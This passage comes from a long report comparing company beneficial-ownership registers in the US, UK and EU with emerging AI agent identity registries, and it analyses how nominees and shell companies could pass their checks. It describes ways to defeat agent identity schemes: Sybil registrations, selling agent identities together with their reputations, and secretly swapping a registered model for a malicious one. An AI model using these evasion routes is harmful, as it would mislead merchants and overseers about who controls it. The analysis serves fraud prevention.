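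FinCEN will also delete what Americans have already filed. *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons* (Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a single sweep of the database to remove domestic companies and anyone FinCEN reasonably believes to be a US person. Information about Americans in filings made after 10 February 2027 will stay. Deletion worries members of law enforcement because it is harder to reverse than the exemption. A later government or a court could restore the duty to report, but it could not easily recover who owned a company in 2024 if that company has since dissolved.

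### The Treasury's reasons and the critics' case

The U.S. Treasury's main argument is that most small companies are honest, yet millions of owners had to file forms or face heavy penalties. In *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called this "a burdensome reporting requirement for millions of law-abiding business owners" and said that removing it would not compromise national security. The department considers foreign shell companies the greater danger because people in sanctioned countries often use them, and it points out that banks still have to ask who owns their corporate customers.

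The law allows the Treasury to exempt a group of companies only if their reports would not serve the public interest and would not be "highly useful" to investigators. The Attorney General and the Secretary of Homeland Security agreed that domestic companies' reports would not be highly useful. GAO found no analysis behind this conclusion in the material published with the interim rule. The Treasury's own 2024 risk assessment had described slow access to ownership information as the most significant gap in the country's defences against money laundering. *Domestic entities off the hook for beneficial ownership reporting under final rule* (Leddy, 2026) reports that, for the final rule, the Treasury argued that the law calls for a balance between useful information and the burden on companies.

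CREW (2025), a Washington ethics watchdog, raised the best objection in its comments on the interim rule. If domestic companies don't report their owners, the authorities cannot know which of them are shells for foreigners. The Treasury's distinction between risky foreign companies and safe domestic ones therefore depends on information that the government has stopped collecting.

GAO cites a money launderer linked to the Sinaloa Cartel who used a series of Wyoming shell companies to disguise about $16.5 million in drug proceeds and was sentenced to ten years in prison. Such cases show that criminals misuse domestic companies but not how often, and FinCEN officials told GAO that one of FinCEN's warnings was based on specific instances, with no evidence of systematic abuse. It is also unclear how many launderers would have reported their ownership truthfully under the old rule. GAO recommended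 only that the Treasury work out how to address the risks the exemption creates, not that it restore the old rule. The Treasury disagreed with the recommendation.

On 27 October 2026, 20 states and the District of Columbia sued to overturn the rule. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026) lists Delaware and Nevada among the plaintiffs. Both were among the states where incorporation services were especially lax in the first round of emails. The plaintiffs argue that the Treasury has rewritten an act of Congress, skipped required steps and put evidence of unsolved crimes at risk. They have asked the federal court in Oregon to halt the deletion while the case proceeds. According to Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* (2026), it is unclear whether FinCEN has already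 begun deleting data.

A federal appeals court upheld the Corporate Transparency Act in December 2025, and the Supreme Court has since declined to hear two challenges to it, as Law360's *Justices Won't Hear Corporate Transparency Act Challenges* reports. The US government could therefore require companies to disclose their owners, but it has chosen not to.

### What banks and states still check

Since 2018, banks and some other financial firms have had to identify and verify the beneficial owners of corporate customers. The new rule leaves that duty in place, but FinCEN has loosened it separately. Since February 2026, a bank has had to do the check only when a customer opens its first account, when the bank learns something that casts doubt on the earlier information, or when its own risk procedures require it. Bisanz and colleagues report that FinCEN also has to revise the underlying bank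 rule, so the duty may change again.

GAO points out that banks check who owns a company when it opens an account, which may be long after the company was formed and after a change of owner. It also notes that some transactions don't go through a bank that has to check. ABA Banking Journal (2026), published by the American Bankers Association, repeats the association's complaint that banks alone cannot carry the burden of identifying the owners of risky companies. Bankers have an interest in sharing that burden, but the field experiments give their complaint some support, since many banks did not ask specifically for the real owner's documents.

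The states, which register companies, know less than one might expect. GAO found that 30 of them ask for the name and address of a limited liability company's members or managers. Members own such a company, while managers run it and need not own any of it. Only three states and the District of Columbia collect information about the shareholders of corporations. Among the five states with the most registrations, practice varies:

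| State | What it collects about limited liability companies |
|---|---|
| California, Florida, Texas | Name or address of a member or manager |
| Delaware | No member or manager, but the company's registered agent must keep a contact person and take steps to verify the customer |
| New York | Beneficial owners since January 2026, but only for companies formed abroad |

A registered agent is the person or firm that accepts legal papers for a company, and it is often an incorporation service. Delaware's check therefore relies on the same kind of firm that the researchers tested by email.

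New York's LLC Transparency Act covers far fewer companies than the state intended, because it borrowed the federal definition of a company that must report, which the Treasury then narrowed. The federal rule does not prevent states from setting their own requirements (Troutman 2026), but bills to do so in California and Maryland failed. State officials told GAO that they mostly wanted ownership information to find problem landlords.

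The Internal Revenue Service also asks applicants for an employer identification number to name one "responsible party" and give that person's identification number. An investigator can start from that name, but the form may leave out others who own or control the company, and a merchant cannot look the name up.

### Britain checks identities

Britain has moved the other way. Since 18 November 2025, Companies House, the company registrar, has required directors and "people with significant control", the legal term for beneficial owners, to verify their identities. They can verify for free through GOV.UK One Login, the government's online identity service, or use an authorised corporate service provider. The second route lets incorporation services carry out official identity checks, although Companies House authorises only those already under anti-money-laundering supervision.

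A new company cannot register until its directors have verified their identities, and its owners then have another 14 days to verify theirs. Existing directors had to verify when their company filed its next annual confirmation statement, so their deadlines were spread over 12 months.

Companies House's *Identity verification is making the UK's company register more trustworthy* (2026) reports that after one year around 90% of live companies had complied, and that it had verified more than 12 million appointments (roles at a company, of which one person can hold several). The process led to over 75,000 corrections to personal data and exposed 14,000 inaccurate addresses for people with significant control. These changes improved the register, though a wrong address may be a typing error and is weak evidence of crime.

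Verification proves that a person exists and has agreed to use their own name, but not that they control the company. A nominee such as SP Trading's director could pass the check with her own passport. British law also sets no limit on how many companies one verified person can direct, so a nominee can still be the named director of hundreds. Companies House can now link those appointments to one verified identity, which should make such a nominee easier to spot if someone checks.

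Directors must verify their identity before a company is formed, so nobody can form one without at least one verified name. But the declared owner has 14 days to verify their own identity, and the company can trade in the meantime. Software that signs up for services in seconds can do far more in two weeks than someone attempting a property fraud.

### The companies that have not verified

The first people the Insolvency Service prosecuted over identity verification don't look much like shell-company operators. A London court convicted three directors of two companies in September 2026. According to the Insolvency Service's *Directors warned to verify identities with Companies House* (2026), two had acted as directors while unverified, and the third had verified his own identity but let an unverified fellow director carry on. The fines were £80, £166 and £307, plus costs and a surcharge.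 Both unverified directors completed the check before they came to court.

So some unverified directors are real people who are late to verify their identity. Others may not exist, or may not know that they are directors. Prosecutions are a poor measure of how many do not exist or do not know, because the authorities can only prosecute people they can find.

Shareflo's *Extent of UK Director fraud could be greater than previously thought* estimates how many companies have directors who have not verified their identity. Shareflo sells software for managing shares and company filings, and it did the analysis itself using public data. A company cannot file its confirmation statement until every director has verified, so Shareflo looked for companies that were late with this filing. Among more than 3 million active private companies, it counted 52,397 that had fallen well behind by the start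 of September 2026 but had not been so far behind a year earlier. It left out companies with no human director. By 19 September, 13,401 had caught up. In another 5,321, every director seemed to have verified elsewhere, so something else was probably causing the delay. That left 33,675 companies with at least one director for whom Shareflo found no sign of verification.

The number of companies between one and twelve months late had more than doubled in a year, while shorter delays rose only a little. The new requirement is the obvious explanation for the delays, but it doesn't explain why directors have not verified their identities. Shareflo suggests that many cannot prove who they are, and notes that the companies cluster in poorer urban areas and in trades such as catering, transport and construction. But one would also expect those areas and trades to have failing businesses, overworked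 owners, and people without a passport or a recent phone.

A quarter of the overdue companies caught up in under three weeks, which suggests that many of the rest are just slow. Shareflo acknowledges that its research does not show that any individual company is fraudulent. The figure of 33,675, about 1% of the companies Shareflo examined, is best read as a count of companies worth checking. It could overstate fraud, or understate it because a company run by a verified nominee would not be counted.

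Companies House expects every company to have complied, or to be on a path to compliance or enforcement, by the end of March 2027. It also plans to mark overdue verifications on the public register. This would help a relying party, such as a merchant, more than a prosecution would, because they could see the warning before dealing with the company.

### Europe's registers and the right to privacy

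A 2018 EU directive required member states to let anyone see who owned a company. In November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down that requirement in a case about Luxembourg's register, ruling that unlimited public access interfered too much with privacy and the protection of personal data. Authorities, and firms required to check their customers, kept their access, but everyone else needed a "legitimate interest".

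Another case soon followed, in which several Italian fiduciary companies objected to reporting their clients. These companies manage assets under contracts called trust mandates, which can keep the client's name hidden. Courthouse News reports that they also challenged the phrase "legitimate interest" as too vague. On 21 May 2026 the court ruled that members of the public with a legitimate interest can access information on who benefits from trust mandates, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Anti-money laundering* (2026). But owners won the right to ask a court for temporary protection if a register refuses to exempt them from disclosure, and eucrim's *ECJ* explains that the court must be able to grant it while it considers the case.

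An ownership register can hold accurate information and still be useless to its intended users if they can't access it. Italy's register was partly unusable during litigation. LCA Studio Legale's *Italy's Beneficial Ownership Register* (2026) describes how consultation and requests for access remained suspended after an Italian court order of May 2024. Mondaq's *Beneficial ownership register* lists the authorities as having unrestricted access, but *Beneficial Ownership Gaps Mar Italy's Otherwise Solid FATF Scorecard* (2026) reports that FATF criticised Italy in April 2026 for blocking access even to law enforcement.

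From 10 July 2027, an EU regulation will apply one definition of beneficial ownership in every member state, normally a holding of 25% or more, and will require nominee shareholders and directors to disclose whom they act for. Under the accompanying directive, registers must also verify the information companies send them. The nominee rule addresses the problem in the SP Trading case by making it an offence for nominees to stay silent, which might previously have been legal. The rule still depends on a nominee telling the truth or an investigator finding the private contract.

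Under the directive, some people who are about to do business with a company also have a legitimate interest if they want to avoid a link to money laundering. A register normally has 12 working days to answer a first request. That may be fast enough for someone buying a factory, but a merchant deciding whether to accept an order from an AI agent needs an answer before the customer goes elsewhere.

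The European Commission wants to make companies quicker to form. In January 2026, its president, Ursula von der Leyen, promised a new type of company, "EU Inc", that founders could register entirely online within 48 hours. Faster registration need not weaken identity checks, since software can compare a face with a passport in minutes, but it leaves less time for anyone to ask whether the person with the passport is the real owner.

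### Have the reforms changed anyone's behaviour?

When Findley and colleagues repeated their emails in 2020 and 2021, incorporation services were no more likely to ask for identification than they had been a decade earlier. That result predates the American database and British verification, so it doesn't measure the effect of either.

The American database has barely been tested. GAO's *Illicit Finance* (2026) found that FinCEN let six federal law enforcement agencies search it in a pilot. Their searches fell sharply in October 2024 and generally stayed low until March 2026, and three of the six left the pilot. FinCEN blamed lawsuits, changes to the programme and the interim rule. The interim rule cannot explain the fall, which came five months earlier, but it gave investigators little reason to come back. Another 22 agencies were seeking access in August 2025, so there was some demand.

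These numbers don't support much of a conclusion. Few people searched the database. It may have been of little use, as the Treasury argues, or people may have stopped searching because they could see that it was about to lose nearly all its companies. Neither side can point to a period when the register was complete, open to the agencies that wanted it and safe from closure.

Britain's verification requirement could provide better evidence. Each company's deadline depended on the date of its annual statement, which for most companies has little to do with honesty. A researcher could compare companies that had to verify early in the year with similar ones that had to verify late, and see whether more of the early group dissolved, replaced their directors or moved abroad. The researcher could also look for a sudden rise in new directors who each sit on many boards, which would suggest that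 owners were hiring nominees instead of coming forward.

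## What do agent identity registries verify?

Most agent registries verify that someone holds a cryptographic key or controls an internet domain. A few also verify that a company exists and that a living person is authorized to sign for it. The main operators' published documents do not require registrants to disclose who owns or controls that company, so a nominee who can pass a company register's checks could probably pass an agent registry's too.

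### An early academic proposal

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an early academic paper on the idea, proposed an ID modeled on an aircraft's tail number, which an inspector can use to find that particular plane's maintenance history. Each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's chat session, would get its own ID. Two sessions with the same model can behave very differently if, say, an attacker has hijacked one of them.

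An ID in this scheme consists of a unique identifier and attributes such as safety test results, past incidents or the name of the company running the system. The user's identity could be an attribute too, but Chan and colleagues thought including it might suit only high-stakes uses, and that perhaps only government authorities should see it.

In one example from Chan and colleagues, a scammer's agent creates many sub-agents through different AI companies, and each sub-agent makes phone calls. If every sub-agent's ID links back to the original agent, police can trace the calls to one user. Chan and colleagues concede that the scammer could run the software on his own computer without IDs. A user could also break the link by copying the instructions into a new session by hand.

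Anyone relying on an ID needs to know that nobody altered it in transit, that the named author issued it, that it belongs to the agent presenting it, and that the author is trustworthy. Existing cryptography can guard against tampering, forgery and impersonation. Chan and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the author is trustworthy and whether the attributes are accurate, so their work does not address the problem of nominees.

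Chan and colleagues also accept that people could lend their IDs, but expect the risk to the lender's reputation to discourage this. Somebody who forms a thin company just to lend its ID has no reputation to lose. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where AI systems make payments or contact people, and want services to stay open to systems without an ID. A later paper, *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), adds that thieves could steal IDs and that a scheme built on web certificates inherits the security flaws of the firms that issue the certificates.

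### Creating the key

An agent identity begins with a pair of keys. The operator's software can usually generate them for free in a fraction of a second, and doing so proves nothing about the operator.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes making identities scarcer by tying keys to hardware. Many computers contain a security chip with a secret key that is certified by the manufacturer and is supposed to be impossible to copy. In the proposal, a registrar checks the manufacturer's certificate and sends the agent a secret that only that chip can decrypt. If the agent returns the decrypted secret, it must have access to a genuine chip. Each chip can back only one identity in a given registry, even after that identity is retired, so registering a thousand identities there requires a thousand chips.

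This makes a Sybil attack more expensive without identifying anyone. A contact address for a human operator is optional, and Drake designed the system to work for agents that have no human operator. Drake calls large-scale identity fraud under the scheme economically infeasible, which seems too strong. USB security keys, which sell for a few tens of dollars each, qualify for the second-highest of five trust levels. Fifty of them would cost far less than a thousand phones. An agent can also enrol at the lowest level with an ordinary software key. Drake suggests a starting limit of 20 such enrolments an hour from one internet address, which still allows 480 a day.

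### Registering the agent

GoDaddy runs a live registry based on the Agent Name Service, which ties each agent to an internet domain. If the domain was bought elsewhere, the registry gives the applicant a random code to publish in the domain's public records, then checks that it appears there. A draft of the service's second version, *Agent Name Service v2 (ANS)* (Courtney, Narajala and colleagues, 2026), also requires a version number, an address where the agent can be reached and a request for a certificate. A link to the principal, such as a legal entity identifier, is optional and only raises the agent's score.

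Courtney and colleagues illustrate the problem they want to solve with a payment agent that has to send $50,000 to a supplier's invoicing agent. An attacker has registered a domain that resembles the supplier's and obtained a valid web certificate for it. The usual kind of certificate, they write, "proves only that someone controls the domain". But the minimum registration with the Agent Name Service depends on the same proof, so the attacker could register the imitation domain there too. The payment agent would be safe only if it already knew the supplier's real domain or required one of the optional identifiers.

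GoDaddy's *Discover Verified AI Agents* promises "No more uncertainty about who operates an agent or what it actually does." The page describes checks of domain control, certificates and published records, which cannot support that promise. Other companies are already building on these checks. For example, MuleSoft's platform for managing company software uses domain ownership to indicate whether an agent is "trusted and verified", according to its *Register Agents with GoDaddy ANS*.

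Payment networks ask for more. Under Visa's onboarding guide for companies that want their agents to pay with Visa cards, a firm that registers another must supply the other firm's legal name, website, city, country and contact email. It must also give either a tax or business number or the firm's relationship with an acquirer, the bank that handles a merchant's card payments. A contact person's name is optional, and the guide does not mention owners. It refers to further compliance requirements without listing them, so Visa may check more than it publishes. In October 2025, Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol, which lets merchants recognise approved agents. According to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*, Visa would not reveal at the time how many agents it had approved, and its head of growth did not detail the criteria.

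Visa calls the firms that register others "agent enablers". An enabler collects its customers' details, submits them to Visa and connects the customers' agents to the network. Like an incorporation service, it has a commercial reason to accept customers and is also the party closest to them. Visa validates each request, but the guide does not explain how.

The strictest check on a person comes from the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), which runs the worldwide system of company identifiers. Kech (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Verifiable Organizational Identity*, presents GLEIF's argument that the important question about agents is how to identify the organisations behind them and hold them accountable. Accredited issuers already grant companies GLEIF's digital credential, the verifiable Legal Entity Identifier (vLEI).

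GLEIF's *Legal Entity vLEI Credential Framework* (2026) requires the people who will sign for the company to join a live session, typically a video call, where filters and avatars are forbidden. A member of the credential issuer's staff checks their identity documents or accepts a recognised digital identity, such as Singapore's SingPass. Each representative then signs a fresh challenge to show they hold the right key. The issuer must also have verified that the person who appoints these representatives has authority to sign for the company.

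A company with one authorised signatory needs only one representative. The framework does not mention beneficial owners or limit how many companies one person may represent. A nominee could therefore pass this check, just as one could pass Britain's.

### Issuing and presenting a credential

Once an applicant has passed, the registry or issuer signs a statement confirming it. The Agent Name Service issues one certificate for the agent's domain and another for the registered version of its software, then records the event in a log that nobody can edit without detection. The log is good evidence of what the operator declared and when, but not of whether the declaration was true.

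GLEIF requires two members of the issuer's staff to sign each company credential, so one corrupt employee cannot issue it alone. GLEIF also warns in its framework that a valid credential "does not assert that the Legal Entity is trustworthy, honest" or safe to do business with.

The company credential doesn't mention an agent, so GLEIF's *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026) proposes adding an Agent Mandate Credential. For example, a finance director whose role GLEIF's system has verified would sign a mandate allowing an agent to exchange currency up to a certain amount and until a certain date. The agent would present the whole chain of credentials with each instruction, and the payment firm would check it before acting. GLEIF describes this as an "unbroken chain of accountability back to a verified individual within a verified organization". However, the verified individual is the person who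 signed the mandate, who need not own or control the organisation.

Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, an agent signs its request to a merchant and declares whether it intends to browse or buy. It can also indicate whether the customer already has an account with the merchant. The merchant reconstructs the signed text and tests the signature with the agent's public key, according to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*. A valid signature does not verify the agent's declared intention. Mastercard's *Scaling agentic commerce with trust* describes a similar check that the firm delivering a merchant's web pages can carry out, so the merchant needs no new code.

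The Agent Name Service offers three levels of verification, called bronze, silver and gold. Bronze checks the certificates, silver also compares them with the domain's own records, and gold adds a check of the log. Higher levels make registrations harder to fake, but even gold adds no information about who owns the domain.

None of these checks shows which AI model is running, either. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker could register a valid identity, build a good reputation and then secretly swap the model for a malicious one. The Agent Name Service requires a new registration whenever the software changes, but its monitor compares published records and doesn't inspect the running program, so the rule depends on the operator's honesty. Ramil and colleagues propose testing whether an agent behaves as its registered model should. GLEIF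 lists proving what software an agent is running as an unsolved problem.

### Transferring and revoking an identity

Domains often change hands, and Courtney and colleagues describe three ways to detect a change. The registry repeats its domain test at each renewal and new version. A monitor watches the public record of who holds the domain. Finally, the registry detects a conflict if a new operator registers an agent on a domain where another operator's agent is still active, and it must then revoke the old registration.

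These measures would probably miss the sale of a company that holds a domain, because the holder's name stays the same. Somebody selling shelf companies could therefore include in the sale a domain, a registered AI agent and any reputation the agent had built up. Similarly, GLEIF's rules require an issuer to check any new representative, but they do not require a new check when the company changes owners. If the buyer keeps the old director as a nominee, the credential can stay in use.

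Drake's identities are officially non-transferable, but their holders can add new devices in case an old one fails. A seller could use this feature to enrol a buyer's device and then give up the original. If the original device is a USB security key, the seller could post it to the buyer instead.

The power to cancel an identity also varies. A GLEIF-accredited issuer must revoke a company's credential when the company's representatives ask, and a separate procedure covers revocation against the company's wishes. If GLEIF removes an issuer's accreditation, the credentials that issuer granted can remain valid for up to 90 days. This gives honest companies time to find another issuer, but dishonest companies that a careless issuer approved can also keep using their credentials during that time.

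Drake compares the proposed registry to a birth certificate office and would never have it revoke an identity. A registrar could disable a device but could not retire an identity just on suspicion of fraud. That decision would need a central dispute process, run by a governing body that does not exist yet.

Checking a credential every time it is used takes time and money, so a merchant's software may store an earlier result and reuse it. If the credential has been revoked since that check, the merchant won't know, even if the revocation was prompt. GLEIF's working paper doesn't settle how old a stored result may be or who bears the loss if it is wrong.

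### How the main kinds compare

The table also includes company directories, in which a business lists its own agents so that staff can see who runs each one and what it may access. These directories don't need to verify the principal, because the principal is the business itself. An outsider who relies on an entry is therefore trusting the business's own account of its agents.

| Kind of registry | Who may register | What is checked about the principal | Is a company enough? | Can the identity be transferred? | Who can revoke it? |
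|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open blockchain registry, such as ERC-8004 (live) | Anyone | Nothing | Yes, but not required | Yes, by handing over the controlling key | No issuer approves entries, so there is no approval to withdraw |
| Agent Name Service (live at GoDaddy, second version in draft) | Anyone who controls a domain | Control of the domain; company identifier optional | Yes, but not required | A new domain holder must register again; a sale of the company may go unnoticed | The registration authority |
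| Visa's agent scheme (live) | Firms that Visa approves, some through an enabler | Legal name, website, and a business number or acquirer relationship | Yes | Not stated in the onboarding guide | Not stated in the onboarding guide |
| Company directory of internal agents (live) | The company's own staff and systems | Nothing further, since the company is the principal | Yes | As the company decides | The company |
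| GLEIF's vLEI (live for companies, proposed for agents) | Companies with a legal entity identifier | The company's identity, and its representatives' identity and authority | Yes, and required | No, but the company can change owners | The accredited issuer |
| Drake's hardware registry (draft) | Anyone, with a lower trust level for software keys | Nothing; the check covers the device | Yes, but not required | Officially no, but devices can change | Nobody, though devices can be disabled |

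A company is enough to meet the registry's requirements in every row of the table. An operator has little reason to buy one just to join a registry that requires less. A shell company becomes useful to a fraudster when the relying party wants a business name, a tax number or a company credential, so stricter registries create more demand for shell companies.

### What is in use and what is still on paper

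Payment networks are the furthest along. GLEIF reports that Visa and Mastercard have been processing payments by agents in production since December 2025. Both require agents to register and pass verification first. GoDaddy's registry is also open to the public. The vLEI became part of an international standard in 2024, according to GLEIF's *The verifiable LEI (vLEI)*, but that standard concerns people who act for a company. The Agent Mandate Credential is only a proposal. GLEIF has not defined its format or decided whether an agent could pass its authority on to sub-agents.

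*Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) describes two trials in business payments that had got further by November 2026. In a live pilot by Visa and the payment firms BILL and Billtrust, agents pay invoices that the buyer has already approved. Kinexys, the blockchain unit of J.P. Morgan's payments business, has finished the first phase of a test with Hyundai Card. A Hyundai Card agent managed a euro account under a signed mandate, and an agent at Kinexys could carry out a currency trade, refer it to a human or refuse it. Hyundai Card held the account at Kinexys, so this trial is little evidence of how two strangers' agents would establish trust.

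The Courtney and Drake proposals are Internet-Drafts, working documents submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. Neither is an IETF standard. A draft expires after six months unless someone updates or replaces it, and the versions described here were due to expire on 15 October and 24 November 2026. Both proposals come from people with a commercial interest in the outcome. Employees of GoDaddy and Cisco worked on Courtney's draft, and Drake works for 1id.com, which issues identities under Drake's own scheme.

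IETF groups were still discussing what they should identify. Flanagan reports that at a meeting in San Francisco in late 2026, two groups debated the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it, a distinction Chan and colleagues had stressed two years earlier. If an agent creates a sub-agent, it is not obvious which of them a website needs to know about. A separate exploratory session looked at how to trace actions that one party delegates to another.

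In early 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for public input on how to secure AI agents, but this request creates no obligation. The European Union's AI Act requires people to be told that they are dealing with an AI system, but as Chan and colleagues observe, they may still not know which system it is. Courtney and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they cite the request and the Act as signs that both jurisdictions "point toward mandatory verifiable agent identity".

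Doug Cossa, chief information officer for the US intelligence community, said in August 2026 that agencies had no unified system for identifying their own AI agents and needed one. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) likens the requirement to a digital birth certificate. Cossa's office planned to start pilots that autumn. The aim is to control what agents can do with government data, so the system would resemble a company's internal directory and would not help a merchant identify a stranger's agent.

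### What a valid credential tells a merchant

Suppose GLEIF's mandate is already in use, and an agent orders a thousand phones for a company formed three weeks ago. The company has one director, who passed the video check and signed the agent's mandate. The merchant's software successfully verifies every link in the chain.

| What the merchant knows | What the merchant does not know |
|---|---|
| The agent's key signed this order, and nobody has altered it since | Whether anyone at the company wanted the order, or an attacker manipulated the agent |
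| The company exists and is three weeks old | Whether it has any money, staff or real business |
| The director is a real person who may sign for the company | Whether the director runs the company or takes instructions from someone else |
| The director authorised the agent to spend this much | Whether the agent still runs the software that the director authorised |
| The credential was valid at the last check | Whether the company has been sold since the director's video call |
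| No other customer has this company's identifier | Whether the same person controls several of the merchant's other customers |

How much the gaps matter depends partly on how the company pays. If the merchant is paid before the phones leave the warehouse, it does not need to know whether the company has any staff. But it could lose the whole value of the order if the company wants 30 days' credit. Payment in advance would not help if the person giving the director instructions were under sanctions.

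The merchant could look for that person in a company register. A British company's entry would normally name a declared owner, and after three weeks the 14-day deadline for verifying that owner's identity would have passed. If the company were registered in Delaware, the state would not have collected the owner's name.

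## Who is behind the entries in open agent registries?

A merchant who looks up an agent in an ERC-8004 registry may not even find a company name to check. The recorded owner is a wallet, a blockchain account controlled by whoever holds its private key. Researchers who studied about 173,000 of these entries found that on two of three blockchains, the top 1% of wallets held more than half of the entries. Most entries did not lead to a usable agent, and most reviews came from reviewers who appeared to be working together. The researchers did not try to identify the people behind the wallets, and their findings are not evidence of crime.

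### What an entry contains

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis published the first draft of the *ERC-8004* standard in August 2025 to help agents from different organisations find one another and decide whether to do business. The standard describes three registries, each a program that runs on a blockchain without an administrator.

The identity registry gives each agent a number and records which wallet owns it. An entry can also point to a registration file with the agent's name, a description, a picture and the addresses of its services. In Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, the file has no field for a responsible person or company, though an operator can link to a digital identity kept elsewhere. Operators can also add the file after registering, so some entries contain little more than a number and a wallet. *ERC-8004* warns that the system cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities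 are "functional and non-malicious".

The reputation registry stores reviews. The later draft required reviewers to have the agent's permission and to give scores between 0 and 100. The version now in use has neither rule, according to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026). Anyone with a wallet can review an agent without having dealt with it. The program blocks only the agent's registered owner and operators, and they can get around this by opening another wallet.

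The validation registry is meant to hold independent checks of an agent's work, such as those made by someone who repeats the job and compares the results. Xiong and colleagues found no working validation registry on the blockchains they studied, so for now someone deciding whether to trust an agent has only its identity entry and reviews.

### Selling an agent's identity

Each identity is a non-fungible token, a unique digital item that its owner can sell or give away. Its number and reviews stay with it when it changes hands. The program clears only the payment address, which the new owner has to set again. RNWY, which sells a non-transferable alternative, gives the example of an agent that builds six months of clean reputation before its owner sells it to a stranger.

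The buyer of a shelf company also acquires a history that somebody else created. But unlike a token, a shelf company is a legal person. A token sale is also easier to see because it leaves a dated public record, whereas most American states don't collect the names of a corporation's shareholders. A careful merchant could therefore ignore any reviews written before an agent's last sale.

A seller can avoid creating that record by handing over the wallet's private key instead of the token. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposed extension to the standard, blocks all token transfers, but this can't stop people from sharing a key.

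Another proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8217*, would tie an agent's entry to a second token, which might represent a project or a character. Whoever owned the second token would control the agent, so the agent could change hands without any change to its own ownership record. This is like GT Group selling VicAm, the company that held SP Trading's shares, instead of SP Trading itself. The sale of the second token would still be public, but a merchant would have to know to look for it.

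Early transfers of registry entries don't look like a trade in reputations. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (Liu, 2026) covers the first 10,000 entries on Ethereum and records 1,961 transfers in roughly the first two weeks. More than four-fifths happened within about a day and a half of the first registration, when entries had hardly any reputation to sell.

Some transfers only deliver new identities to their recipients. Xiong and colleagues report that an account on the Base blockchain associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 new identities and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Nookplot resembles an incorporation service in that it obtains identities in bulk and distributes them. The blockchain does not show whether Nookplot checked who the recipients were.

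### Who holds the entries?

Xiong and colleagues collected every registration and review on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from each registry's launch until 13 May 2026. They also downloaded the registration files that they could reach. Their main results differ considerably between the three blockchains:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registrations | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
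| Registered in batches | 48.3% | Under 0.1% | 7.8% |
| Held by the top 1% of wallets | 58.5% | 12.1% | 54.9% |
| No link to a registration file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
| Valid file that declares a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Reviews from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no other reviews | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

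(The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for the last row: 15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%.)

On Ethereum, 446 transactions created 15,607 identities, and the largest created 182. Liu found that the first 10,000 identities were registered in under eight hours. Those identities belonged to 394 wallets, ten of which held 51.4% of them. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) also found that a few wallets owned a large share of the agents.

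The number of wallets can overstate or understate the number of people behind the entries, however. Ownership on BNB Smart Chain looks widely spread, yet 49,187 agents, nearly all of them on that chain, share the description "AI-driven multi-chain trading agent with on-chain reputation". The ownership figures are consistent with a platform creating these agents for tens of thousands of customers, or with a single operator using tens of thousands of wallets. Batch figures can also mislead. One unidentified address on BNB Smart Chain received 3,200 identities, but none of them counts as part of a batch because someone had registered them one at a time.

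In other cases, the ownership figures may understate the number of people involved. A project called UniAgent holds 1,243 identities in a shared account and uses them to represent different assets. Another project, Olas, holds 605 identities linked to separate services. Each of these accounts appears as one large owner, but different people may run the agents.

The share of entries with a usable agent is also uncertain. In their abstract, Xiong and colleagues describe 3%, 4% and 15% of entries as having a "live" service. But they counted services declared in registration files, whether or not those services respond, so the share that works could be lower. It could also be slightly higher, because they rejected any file without exactly the right type label. Including those files raises the shares to 3.5%, 5.2% and 15.9%. On the original figures, about 12,000 of the 173,473 entries declare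 a service in a valid file.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a later and much larger count. Its first version counted 99,448 registrations, and a revision with data to 3 August 2026 counted 386,665. The revised figure covers 26 blockchains, but Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base still account for almost 80% of it. BNB Smart Chain had 238,206 identities, compared with 90,145 in May, an increase of about 1,800 a day if the two counts are comparable.

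Jin and colleagues report 40,591 identities on Base and 29,172 on Ethereum, fewer than Xiong and colleagues had counted almost three months earlier. A running total of registrations cannot fall, so the two teams must have counted differently. Xiong and colleagues counted every registration recorded on the blockchain, including empty ones. The first version of Jin and colleagues' paper used totals from 8004scan, a website for browsing registered agents, which may leave some entries out. If the revision did the same, that would explain the lower numbers. Both studies support an estimate of hundreds of thousands of registrations by now, but the difference between their totals is not a reliable measure of growth.

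Some of the agents appear to be in use. Jin and colleagues found 20,922 identities offering tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to outside software. They sampled 605 wallets linked to such identities on three blockchains and found that 445 had sent at least one transaction during the observation period.

### How the researchers identified coordinated reviewers

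A new wallet usually needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay transaction fees. Xiong and colleagues looked up who had first sent this currency to each reviewer's wallet. If several reviewers had the same first funder, they flagged the whole group as Sybils. They also followed chains in which one reviewer had funded the next.

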